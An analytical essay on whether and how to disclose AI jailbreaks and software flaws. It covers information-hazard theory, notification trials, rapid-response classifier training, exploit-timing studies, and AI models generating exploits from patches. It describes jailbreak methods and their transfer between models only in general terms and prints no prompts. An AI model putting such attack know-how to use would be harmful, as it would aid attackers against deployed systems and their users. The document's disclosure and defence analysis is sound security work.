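Counting attacks treats all of them as equally harmful and all attackers as equally able. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looks instead at the kinds of information that could do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Three of Bostrom's categories apply to attack reports. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in an attack report, an exact jailbreak prompt. A general idea can be hazardous even without the data, because a capable reader can work out the details. Drawing attention to something already public can also add risk, because an adversary has many possible methods to choose from and benefits when someone else identifies the best ones. Audit reports identify them whenever they rank findings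 by severity.

Removing the prompts from a report lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Secrecy can also backfire, because clumsy suppression can make an idea look more valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom's paper catalogues harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of publication, so it cannot by itself justify keeping a finding secret.

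Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, try to weigh how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. For both groups, they ask whether the group would get the knowledge anyway and whether it could use it. For defenders, they also ask how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

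Publication most helps attackers in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on the level of detail. A new insight mainly helps capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves, while ready-made code helps people with little skill, since experts could have rebuilt the code from the published description. This gives some support to publishing the insight and withholding the code, though doing so offers less protection against hostile governments, which may need only the insight.

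In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it was worried about fake text. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students published a replica to show that delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing after this dispute, object that both sides assumed AI resembles software. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

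### Does the software analogy hold?

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure suits software. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it easily. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

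Many of the paper's AI examples are attacks on people, such as criminals using a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. That attack exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no company can patch. A jailbreak is more comparable to a software attack because it targets a digital system that one company usually controls. If the model is hosted, the company can change it for every user at once, which is easier than getting millions of people to install an update.

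Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that repairing a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. There is often no clear line between a model that someone has exploited and one that has made an ordinary mistake. The developer of a spam filter expects some errors, so a single email that gets through is not worth reporting, but a procedure that reliably gets past the filter is. This is a reason why developers need operational detail even more for AI than for software, but not a reason why the public needs it.

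Google has said disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims may be true, since a developer can block known methods without removing the weakness behind them. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, so an attacker would still have had others to try after a developer fixed any one of them.

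Partial fixes are also common in ordinary software. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, warns developers against patching only what the published exploit needs, because the next attacker will replace the steps that no longer work. Unlike ordinary software flaws, jailbreaks have no known fix for the root cause.

In the illustrative model, partial fixes quickly weaken the case for publication. Suppose the finder publishes and the developer responds in three weeks, but the fix stops only half of the attacks. Over 12 weeks there are nine attacks before the fix and 13.5 after it, or 22.5 in all, compared with 12 if the finder stays silent. Publication would lead to fewer attacks than silence only if the fix stopped more than about 89% of attacks. A private report followed by the same fix leads to 7.5 attacks, so coordinated disclosure is less sensitive to a partial fix than immediate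 publication is. Deciding what to publish when the embargo ends is harder, because the details will still be useful to attackers.

The other difference is that one attack may work on many models. CyberScoop's interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) covered jailbreaks that researchers had found on small, freely downloadable models and that also worked on the most advanced systems. Suppose one attack works on five models, each with its own developer and each attacked once a week. If the finder stays silent, the total is 60 attacks. If the finder tells only one developer, who acts, the total falls only to 51. If the finder publishes and all five developers respond, it is 45. If all five receive a private report and act on it, it is 15. But if one of the five models is open-weight, so that nobody can recall or repair its copies, publication leads to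 72.

The software industry has dealt with shared flaws before. In October 2001, a Finnish research group found a weakness in a protocol that many vendors used to manage network equipment. Schneier wrote in 2002 that the group decided not to publish because the problem was so large, and that CERT spent months coordinating repairs. Large embargoes are also fragile. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that in 2026 a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

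The analogy with software supports telling every affected developer privately and quickly. It supports publishing the full details afterwards much less strongly, because the usual reason for publishing is that the fix has made them harmless. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, Schneier's exception for serious flaws that nobody can easily fix seems a better guide than the general rule.

### The value of another jailbreak paper

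Academic researchers publish many papers on new jailbreaks. A 2025 essay on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a leading machine-learning conference, argues that most of these papers add little. It compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for higher scores. A typical paper takes a known method, such as wrapping a request in fiction, and reports a success rate a few points higher on models already known to be vulnerable. Researchers still test new defences with one of the original automated attacks and rarely with its later variants, which suggests that the slight improvements were not very useful.

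The essay is equally critical of papers that defeat a patch with a small change to the old attack. Researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place, so another demonstration teaches them little. By the calculation above, such a paper may slightly raise the attack rate while doing almost nothing to bring a better fix closer.

The strongest reply is that developers and researchers often overrate their defences until someone breaks them. The essay accepts this and still supports publishing attacks on defences that their designers claim are robust, and on new kinds of system, such as agents or models that take images as input. Published attacks may also influence defences years later. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attack from a 2023 paper, and pointed to the company's newer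 safety classifiers as a relevant response. The connection is plausible, but Willison did not show that the paper led to the classifiers.

Some of the essayist's colleagues also defended ordinary papers. They said that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, and that small projects train people who may later make larger discoveries. Other colleagues thought that models were becoming harder to break in practice. The essay attributes most of that progress to complicated systems whose workings outsiders cannot see. These systems' defences still fail against the best attacks, and outsiders find it harder to tell why.

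Researchers with minor results can also argue that someone else would have published the same attack within months. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in the field could use it. They propose that researchers instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. For a small variation on a known jailbreak, the answer is probably to send the prompts to the developers and publish little or nothing. For an attack that breaks a supposedly strong defence, publishing the type of method and its success rate would warn people who rely on that defence, but other researchers would still need access to the attack to check the result.

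## Experiments on whether detail helps defenders fix problems

The calculations in the previous section used invented repair times. Real evidence on what prompts people to repair a flaw comes mostly from trials outside AI, with people who run websites and networks. In a typical trial, researchers scan the internet for systems with the same flaw, send their owners different notices, and keep scanning to see who repairs it. They don't notify a control group of owners until the end, because people also update or shut down systems for unrelated reasons.

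### Long notices and short ones

The clearest result in favour of detail comes from an early trial. *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) studied websites that were spreading malware. Sixteen days after a detailed notice, owners had cleaned up 62% of the sites, compared with 45% of those that received no notice. After one day, the figures were 32% and 13%. Notices with only a minimal description of the malware worked about as well as sending nothing. These sites were already infected, though, and a good description of an infection may be most of what an owner needs to remove it.

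*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger trial covering roughly 310,000 machines and 12,000 contacts. It involved three kinds of flaw: industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that let in too much traffic over the newer internet protocol IPv6, and servers that attackers could use to flood a victim with traffic.

Some contacts received a short email that named the problem and its impact. Others received the same email with a link to a page of details. A third group received a long email that explained how the researchers had found the flaw, what it was and how to repair it. The researchers also asked national computer emergency response teams to pass on some of the warnings. For two of the flaws, a quarter of the contacts served as a control group. The firewall flaw had no control group because a study describing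 it was about to appear, and the researchers thought it irresponsible to leave anyone uninformed. They used the repair rate in the 25 days before the notices as the baseline instead, which is a weaker comparison.

Long emails sent directly to the operators worked best, according to the full results in Li's dissertation, *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (2019). After two weeks, the repair rate for firewalls was 2.4 times the baseline, and the rate for industrial systems was three times that of the control group. None of the notices had a significant effect on the flooding servers, whose operators had probably heard the warning before. Even in the most successful group, at most 18% of contacts had repaired anything, and many of those had repaired only some of their machines. A second email a month later made no difference.

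The advantage of long emails over short ones is less certain. After two days, long emails had produced about 56% more repairs, but the gap then narrowed, and it was not statistically significant after Li corrected for multiple comparisons. Long emails did lead to fewer requests for more information. Of the 23 contacts who made such requests, 15 had received the short email without a link and only three had received the long one.

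### A live demonstration of the attack

The long emails added attack detail and repair instructions together. *Make Notifications Great Again* (Cetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing attack detail alone. The flaw it studied let anyone on the internet change the records that direct a domain's web traffic and email. Every notice explained how the researchers had found the flaw, what harm it could do and how to repair it. Half of the notices also linked to a page where recipients could try the attack on their own system. As a safe proof of concept, the page added a harmless record and removed it ten minutes later.

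The researchers ran the trial three times, emailing different people each time. The table shows the share of contacts who fixed the problem, excluding those the emails didn't reach.

| Who received the notice | Days | No notice | Standard notice | Notice with demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of the vulnerable servers | 19 | 5.0% | 14.2% | 18.4% |
| Owners of the affected domains | 19 | 4.6% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
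| Network operators | 13 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 8.1% |

Notices clearly increased repairs, but adding a link to a demonstration made no significant difference. Demonstrations could still be useful. Only 7% to 15% of the people who received the link visited the page, so the trial mostly measured the effect of offering a demonstration. With about 260 server operators in each group, it could also easily have missed a real gain of a few percentage points.

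Almost 60% of the server operators who visited the page made the repair within 19 days, compared with around 10% of those who didn't. Cetin and colleagues think this is mainly because people who were already willing to act were more likely to visit. In the first campaign, 88 of 192 attempts to use the page failed because the visitor entered a domain that didn't match the vulnerable server. A recipient who can't reproduce an attack may wrongly conclude that the system is safe, so instructions for reproducing it need to be easy to follow.

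### How many people read the report

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, examined why so few notices lead to repairs. They divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. Four groups received notices, each through a different channel: standard email addresses such as "webmaster", the domain's registered contact, the hosting provider, or response teams and similar trusted bodies. The fifth group received no notice. Each notice linked to a technical report on the flaw, its impact and how to fix it.

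Nearly all the sites ran old versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and their owners only had to install an update. After about a month, between 25% and 27% of the notified WordPress sites were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23% of the control group. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws in their own code, which the owners probably didn't know about. The reports for these sites included a working demonstration and a list of the files involved. About 13% of the notified sites in this group were repaired, compared with 2% of the control group. Nine of the 93 repairs were due to a fix in one shared component that, by chance, no site in the control group used. Without those nine, the rate would still be about 11%.

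Stock and colleagues sent 35,832 reports, but recipients opened only 2,064, or 5.8%. When someone opened a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Many emails bounced or went unanswered, and intermediaries often failed to pass the warnings on. Ten of the 20 national response teams replied without opening any reports, and the researchers suspect those teams never forwarded the warnings.

After the trial, the researchers emailed the full details to the control group instead of sending a link. WordPress owners who received this longer message made fewer repairs, possibly because its many links set off spam filters. This appears to contradict the result for long emails in the trial by Li and colleagues, but the comparison is weak because the researchers sent these messages later, rather than to a randomly chosen group at the same time as the others.

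A follow-up, *Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018), tested six versions of the email on more than 24,000 sites, varying the format, digital signature, sender's name and tone. Some sites had outdated WordPress software, and others had accidentally exposed the complete history of their source code, which can include passwords. The table combines the results for all six versions.

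| | Exposed source code | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites notified | 8,160 | 12,442 |
| Owner viewed the report | 906 (11%) | 818 (7%) |
| Owner viewed the report and then made the repair | 693 (76% of viewers) | 294 (36% of viewers) |
| Repair rate among all notified sites | 24% | 16% |
| Repair rate in the control group | 13% | 14% |

People who open a security report are probably more willing to act in the first place, so the repair rate among viewers does not measure the effect of reading the report. Stock and colleagues also suggest that owners of the exposed source code had more technical skill, and that many of the WordPress sites received little maintenance.

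One version of the email contained an image that let the researchers see when someone had opened the message. Among owners of exposed source code who opened this email but never viewed the report, 24% still made the repair, compared with 13% in the control group. The email's brief description of the problem may have been enough for them to fix it. A long account of the attack may add little when the repair is simple and the reader is competent.

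### Senders, warnings and spam

A more recent German trial tested whether the sender or a warning about consequences would make owners of hacked websites act. In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2025) notified the owners of 581 hacked sites and used 205 others, whose owners were not notified, as a control group. The sites looked normal to their owners but redirected visitors from search engines to fraudulent shops. Each email came from a university, the site's hosting provider or the federal cybersecurity office, and explained how to see the redirects in search results. It gave no warning, warned that the provider might block the site, or warned of damage to the site's reputation.

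Owners repaired 42% of the notified sites within eight weeks. Among the 467 sites with complete daily records, Hennig and colleagues calculated an average repair time of about 52 days without a notice and 40 to 42 days with one. Neither the choice of sender nor the choice of warning made a significant difference. The researchers assigned the warnings at random, but each hosting provider wrote to its own customers, so the comparison between senders is less reliable. An earlier randomised trial, *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, also found that detailed reports increased clean-up and that the sender's reputation did not matter.

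The German researchers then telephoned owners who had not made the repair and interviewed 42 of them. Fourteen did not remember receiving the email or said it had never arrived, and 11 thought it was spam. Four could not reproduce the problem, and only two wanted to repair it but didn't know how. Better repair instructions would therefore have helped few of these owners, although others might have needed them if they had read the email.

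### Making the repair less work

A much larger improvement came from a university's own IT staff. *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation* (Mirian, 2023) describes how a researcher and the IT team at the University of California San Diego redesigned a weekly security email to system administrators. The old email gave the number of serious vulnerabilities on each machine and told administrators to patch them within 24 hours. Administrators had to log in to a separate scanning tool, which required an account, to see what the vulnerabilities were.

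Each new email covered one type of vulnerability, such as missing Windows updates. It included repair instructions and a spreadsheet listing every affected machine and vulnerability. The patching rate rose from 3% to 78%.

The evidence doesn't show that the instructions caused the whole increase. Mirian compared the rates before and after the change at one university, and describes no group that continued to receive the old email. Several things changed at once, and administrators said in interviews that the old email had been easy to ignore because it looked the same every week. They also patched browsers and the video-calling program Zoom much more readily than operating systems, so a change in the mix of vulnerabilities could have affected the rate. Still, the increase is large enough that the redesign probably helped a good deal. Mirian lists instructions and inventories among the additions,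 but no explanations of how an attack would work.

Researchers may also achieve more by working with national response teams over time than by sending a single email. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) covers the same domain-record flaw as the demonstration trial. After six months of discussions with these teams, the operators of nearly 54% of vulnerable servers had dealt with the problem, though some would have done so anyway.

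### What each trial varied

None of these trials isolates the effect of pairing an exploitation path with a mitigation.

| Trial | What differed between notices | Why it does not isolate the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore | Amount of detail about the infection | It compared detailed with minimal notices, not attack detail with repair advice |
| Li and colleagues | Length, recipient and language | Long emails added attack detail and repair steps together |
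| Cetin and colleagues | A live demonstration of the attack | Every notice already included repair advice |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Delivery channel | Every report covered both the flaw and the repair |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Email format, sender's name and tone | All owners could obtain the same kind of report |
| Hennig and colleagues | Sender and warning | Every email described the attack in the same way |
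| Mirian | Repair instructions, layout and several other things | All the changes happened at once, with no control group |

A trial of whether attack detail and repair advice work better together would need four versions of the same notice: one with neither, one with only the attack detail, one with only the repair advice, and one with both. If the repair rates are *r*₀, *r*ₐ, *r*ₘ and *r*ₐₘ, in that order, the extra benefit of the combination is *r*ₐₘ − *r*ₐ − *r*ₘ + *r*₀. With invented rates of 10%, 15%, 20% and 35%, the attack detail alone adds 5 percentage points, the repair advice alone adds 10, and both together add 25, so the combination accounts for the remaining 10. A trial with only the first and last versions would find the 25-point gain but couldn't show how much came from the attack detail, the repair advice or their combination.

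### Turning attack examples into a defence

Developers of AI systems can also use attack detail to train a defence, a use that the website trials didn't cover. The developer starts with a few examples of a jailbreak that worked and has a language model write many variants that keep the method but change the wording and the harmful request. The developer adds harmless requests, including some that superficially resemble the attack, so that the safety classifier doesn't learn to block everything with an unusual format. The developer then trains the classifier further on this mixture to distinguish the attacks from the harmless requests, and tests it on examples that were not in the training data.

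*Rapid Response* (2024) tested this approach on a public benchmark. One method, which retrained a classifier, substantially reduced the attack success rate for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. Generating many variants was important for learning from so few examples. The models and attacks tested are now old, but later work has developed the same idea.

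*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that, without updates, the widely used safety classifier LlamaGuard stopped as few as 12% of attempts with a jailbreak method absent from its training. The paper's own system, also called AdaptiveGuard, flags inputs unlike its training data as possible new attacks and learns from them. It recognised 96% of the unfamiliar inputs and, after a median of two updates, blocked every attempt in the test. LlamaGuard took twice as many updates under the same training procedure.

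Learning about new attacks can make a classifier worse at its original task. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 score of 85% on familiar data, and LlamaGuard had 80%. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones, so both systems still made a fair number of mistakes on ordinary material, even though one of them had a perfect record against the new jailbreaks.

By August 2026 a version of this process was running on a live service. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small classifier that labels each conversation as acceptable or not and gives a reason. A separate system monitors the traffic for new forms of jailbreak and new kinds of harmful content. When it confirms one, it starts a round of training to update the classifier. The paper covers six rounds.

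In this design, the current classifier also helps filter the data used to train its successor. That saves human labour, but a blind spot in one version could pass to the next, because the classifier may mislabel the examples the next version most needs to learn from. An outside tester's confirmed examples would be a useful check on this.

These studies support giving developers real examples of an attack, but they don't establish how exact the examples have to be. A developer might be able to generate usable training data from a good description of the method, but would still need the original prompts to confirm that the attack worked and to check whether the fix stopped it.

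### Retesting with variants and harmless requests

As with the email assistant, a repair can pass a retest on the original prompts just by blocking their wording. Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to them, so a retest should use new variants, preferably written by someone who did not build the repair. If the same language model writes both the training and the test variants, they may share phrasing that a real attacker would not use, which would make the repair look more effective than it is.

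Standard benchmarks can't replace these variants. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that most benchmarks for safety classifiers are fixed, so a classifier can score well on them and still fail against attacks that appeared later. Papers on new jailbreaks usually contribute an attack method, but few release test cases that defenders could use.

The number of test attempts also matters. If an attack has a success rate of *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 failed attempts in a row rule out only success rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. In the email example, a 1% success rate was still enough for the scammer. A report of "no successful attacks" should give the number of attempts and describe the variants.

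The retest also has to include harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 real attacks a day. If a repair stops all 100 attacks but raises the rate of false refusals by 0.1 percentage points, it also blocks 10,000 more harmless requests a day, which make up about 99% of the additional refusals. The most informative test cases are harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as a student's chemistry question after a repair against chemical-weapon prompts. An average over all traffic could hide a large increase in refusals of these requests.

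### From website owners to AI developers

The low repair rates in the website trials probably understate how often a good report would lead an AI developer to fix a problem. Most of those notices failed because the right person never read them, but large AI developers have reporting forms and staff to read what comes in. An auditor under contract can also speak to the engineers directly. Delivery can still fail, as with the unanswered report to SpaceXAI, but it should be a smaller problem. The repair rates among people who read the report are a better guide, although they ranged from 36% to 76% in a single study, depending on the flaw and probably on the reader's skill.

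AI findings also tend to be harder to fix. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, distinguish between disclosing a newly discovered flaw and notifying people that their systems still have a known one. Most of the trials notified owners, who only had to install an update or change a setting. An AI developer often has to invent the repair. The closest match is the popular websites with flaws in their own code, where notices raised the repair rate about sixfold. Those repairs took longer than the WordPress ones because someone had to write them.

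Even that comparison is imperfect, because an ordinary website flaw can be fixed completely, and the researchers could scan a site and count it as repaired or not. A developer who responds to a jailbreak report within a day may have blocked only some variants of the attack. A similar trial with AI developers would therefore have to measure how often the attack still succeeds after the repair and how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Repairs that followed government testing of AI models are more directly relevant, but they have no comparison group.

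Incentives may matter more than the content of the notice. Hennig and colleagues describe an earlier German trial in which researchers told website owners about a privacy violation. Between 34% and 76% of owners corrected it, depending on the sender, the message and whether it came by email or letter. Mentioning fines significantly increased the rate. Pressure from a regulator or a major customer may likewise lead an AI developer to fix a flaw that it would otherwise leave alone, no matter how well the report described it.

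The advice that carries over best is to contact the people who can make the repair and give them everything they need without extra steps. The classifier studies support giving AI developers operational detail more strongly than the website trials do, because engineers can use working examples to train a defence and retest it. In the website trials, the notices went privately to the people responsible for the systems or to intermediaries who could reach them, so the results give no reason to publish the same detail.

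## What happened after exploit code became public

Evidence on the effects of publishing exploit code comes from records of real attacks and repairs. Ordinary software has such records because most known flaws have a CVE entry, security sensors log attacks on them, and scanners show which machines still lack a fix. But flaws don't get public exploit code at random, so comparing flaws with and without it gives weaker evidence than the notification trials.

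### The Kenna and Cyentia study

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) compares flaws whose exploit code came out before the vendor's patch with flaws whose code came out afterwards. Exploit code includes proofs of concept and finished attack tools. The security company Kenna supplied repair records from nearly 500 organisations, and the firewall maker Fortinet supplied records of attacks. Of the 59,695 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% showed signs of real attacks, and 1.3% had both.

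When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier relative to the patch date. The previous edition, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), covered 473 exploited CVEs and put the shift at 47 days. The difference grows with the length of the follow-up period, so neither number is a fixed effect of early publication. Cyentia then tested three possible explanations.

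Cyentia rejected the first explanation, that early code helps defenders by prompting them to repair their systems sooner. It compared how quickly organisations fixed the two groups of flaws in the year after each CVE's publication. The mean time to remediation was 63 days when the code came first and 53 days when the patch came first. Organisations took 112 days to fix half of the flaws in the code-first group and 97 days to fix half of those in the patch-first group.

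Cyentia also rejected a second explanation, that early code only makes attacks visible sooner. If attackers had been exploiting the flaws all along and the code had helped security firms write signatures, the patterns sensors use to recognise attacks, detections should jump as soon as a signature comes out. Sensors somewhere did detect attacks on 17% of the CVEs on the first day of a signature's use, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded exploitation. Signatures also tended to arrive later when the code preceded the patch.

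Cyentia tested the remaining explanation, that early code lets attackers start sooner, by comparing exploited flaws that had public code with those that had none. Attack activity was nearly 15 times as high for flaws with public code, and it was spread over six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely on a victim's machine, the difference was nearly 30-fold. Cyentia concluded that releasing code before a patch, and perhaps releasing it at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

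### Why the true effect may be smaller

The 15-fold difference compares flaws that have code with flaws that don't, so it can't show the effect of releasing the same code earlier or later. The two groups also differ in other ways. For example, flaws in popular products attract both researchers who write exploit code and criminals who would attack without it. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that some types of weakness are much more likely than others to get public code, and that a higher severity score slightly raises the chance. Cyentia's comparison within one dangerous class of flaw accounts for some of these differences, but not for product popularity. The study reports ruling out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, but it tested only three.

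Attacks can also lead to exploit code, since researchers sometimes write it because attacks have already begun. Public code also makes detection signatures easier to write, so sensors may catch a larger share of the attacks on these flaws. Some of the recorded activity may come from security staff, because legitimate testing tools include the same code.

The starting dates cause another problem. Suppose exploit code for two flaws appears on day 45 and attacks on both begin on day 60, but the first flaw's vendor releases a patch on day 30 and the second's on day 90. Attacks then begin 30 days after the patch for the first flaw and 30 days before it for the second, a 60-day difference even though the attackers behaved identically. Some of the 98 days may reflect slow vendors rather than early code. Cyentia counted repair time from the publication of the CVE, and customers can't install a patch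 that doesn't exist yet, so the extra ten days in the code-first group may be partly the wait for the vendor.

Kenna commissioned the study and selected the data from its own customers. It sells software that tells organisations which flaws to fix first, partly by tracking exploit code, so it benefits if the study finds that such code is a warning sign. But some of the study's results weaken that case. Cyentia called the link between published code and attacks across vendors "fairly loose". Attackers exploited a far larger share of Adobe's flaws than of any other vendor's. Apple had the second-highest share of flaws with public code, but its rate of attacks was not correspondingly high.

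Attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public exploit code and about 2.6% of the rest, so public code is a useful warning. But about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code, so withholding code would not have stopped those attacks. Published code probably helps attackers, but these data can't show by how much.

### How soon code appears

Householder and colleagues studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, about 4%. Half of those exploits were published within two days, and few customers install a patch that quickly. The mean time to publication was 91 days because some exploits appeared much later.

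Recent counts are higher and harder to interpret. The security vendor Flashpoint (*Global Threat Intelligence Report*, 2026) reports that 19% of the vulnerabilities it collected in the first half of 2026 already had public or functional exploit code. Another vendor, VulnCheck (2026), tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws that received a CVE in 2025. It linked much of the growth to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which don't work. A published exploit is therefore less reliable evidence than before that an attacker has a usable tool.

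### Vendors release patches, customers install them

Cyentia also inferred from its repair times that publishing exploit code early does little to make vendors release patches sooner. Its data can't show whether that is true, because they record when customers installed patches, not when vendors released them.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) concluded that disclosure speeds up patches. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study covered disclosure of the flaw, which need not include working exploit code, so the result supports setting a deadline for disclosing flaws more than it supports publishing exploits.

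The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes data that the team released. In the raw figures for 2001 to 2003, vendors took longer to patch flaws that were public than flaws they had learned of privately. The post suggests this is because people tend to report the most serious flaws privately and vendors deal with those first. It then fits a statistical model and interprets the result as private disclosure making patches take 35% longer. That interpretation seems to be backwards, because the model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive effect means faster patches, as it does for severe flaws in the same model. The model also fits the data poorly, and the post is weak evidence for either side.

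Arora and colleagues may be right about vendors even if Cyentia is right about customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that immediate publication cuts a vendor's patch time from 60 days to 30, and that customers then take 50 days to install the patch. Customers are protected on day 80 instead of day 110, but attackers have the published details for all 80 days. If the finder waits for the patch before publishing, attackers have the details for only 50 days before customers are protected.

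In Cyentia's data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. Cyentia credits frequent automatic updates and well-run disclosure programmes for the faster repairs.

### From patch to exploit in hours

Anyone can compare software before and after a patch to find the flaw that the patch repairs. Until recently, few people could turn that knowledge into a working exploit, and it took them days or weeks. AI systems were still unreliable at related tasks in 2025. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the best three of 20 AI agents on 80 real flaws in web software and found that the agents performed poorly when given incomplete information.

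CVE-Genie, another system from that year, did better on a larger set. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes how its agents turn a CVE entry into an exploit that a program can check. According to *FORGE* (2026), it reproduced 51% of 841 CVEs at an average cost of $2.77 each. It ran out of time or money in 198 of the failures and could not set up the vulnerable software in 110.

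In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) then measured how long the company's models needed to develop exploits from new patches. The models received the vulnerable and patched versions of each program and a description of the changes, but no existing proof of concept. For Windows, they had no source code and worked from the compiled program and Microsoft's short public notice. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test.

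| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first trigger | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of the exploits | Not stated | $15,700 |
| Time before users have the fix | Median of 19 days until release | 7 days to reach 90% of devices |

The first working Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Mythos triggered 13 of the 14 Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited.

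A real attack would take longer, because the Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic's public models did worse, even with their safeguards off. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit. But the tests date from June 2026, and newer models will probably need less time.

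Records of attacks show a more modest change. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 23% of them on or before the day the CVE entry was published, down from 29% in 2025. Those attacks began too early to depend on the entry, so they are a poor test of how fast AI turns patches into exploits.

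Flaws first exploited between one and 31 days after publication are a better test of whether attackers are working faster. By VulnCheck's counts, their share rose from 9% (80 of 884) in 2025 to 15% (75 of 495) in the first half of 2026. The rise is consistent with faster attacks, but the numbers are small, and changes in what VulnCheck detects could also explain it. About 61% of the 495 flaws in the 2026 group had been public for more than a month before the first known attack.

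### More reports than people can check

AI has also increased the number of flaws that people report. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject on 30 July 2026. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many of these were duplicates or false alarms, and a polished report was no longer a sign of a real flaw. Participants named triage, the work of checking and ranking reports, as the main bottleneck, and said that repairs were not keeping up either.

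The participants chose to attend and described their own experience, so their answers don't measure the average increase. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security objected to calling the rise in CVEs a catastrophe, because only a small share of CVEs need urgent action.

A developer takes one to eight hours to check a report, according to *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide for people who maintain free software. A batch of 100 reports could therefore take 100 to 800 hours to check before anyone repairs anything. The guide asks finders to send a proof of concept, a proposed patch and test cases with each report, and tells them to keep the proof of concept private until a fix is available.

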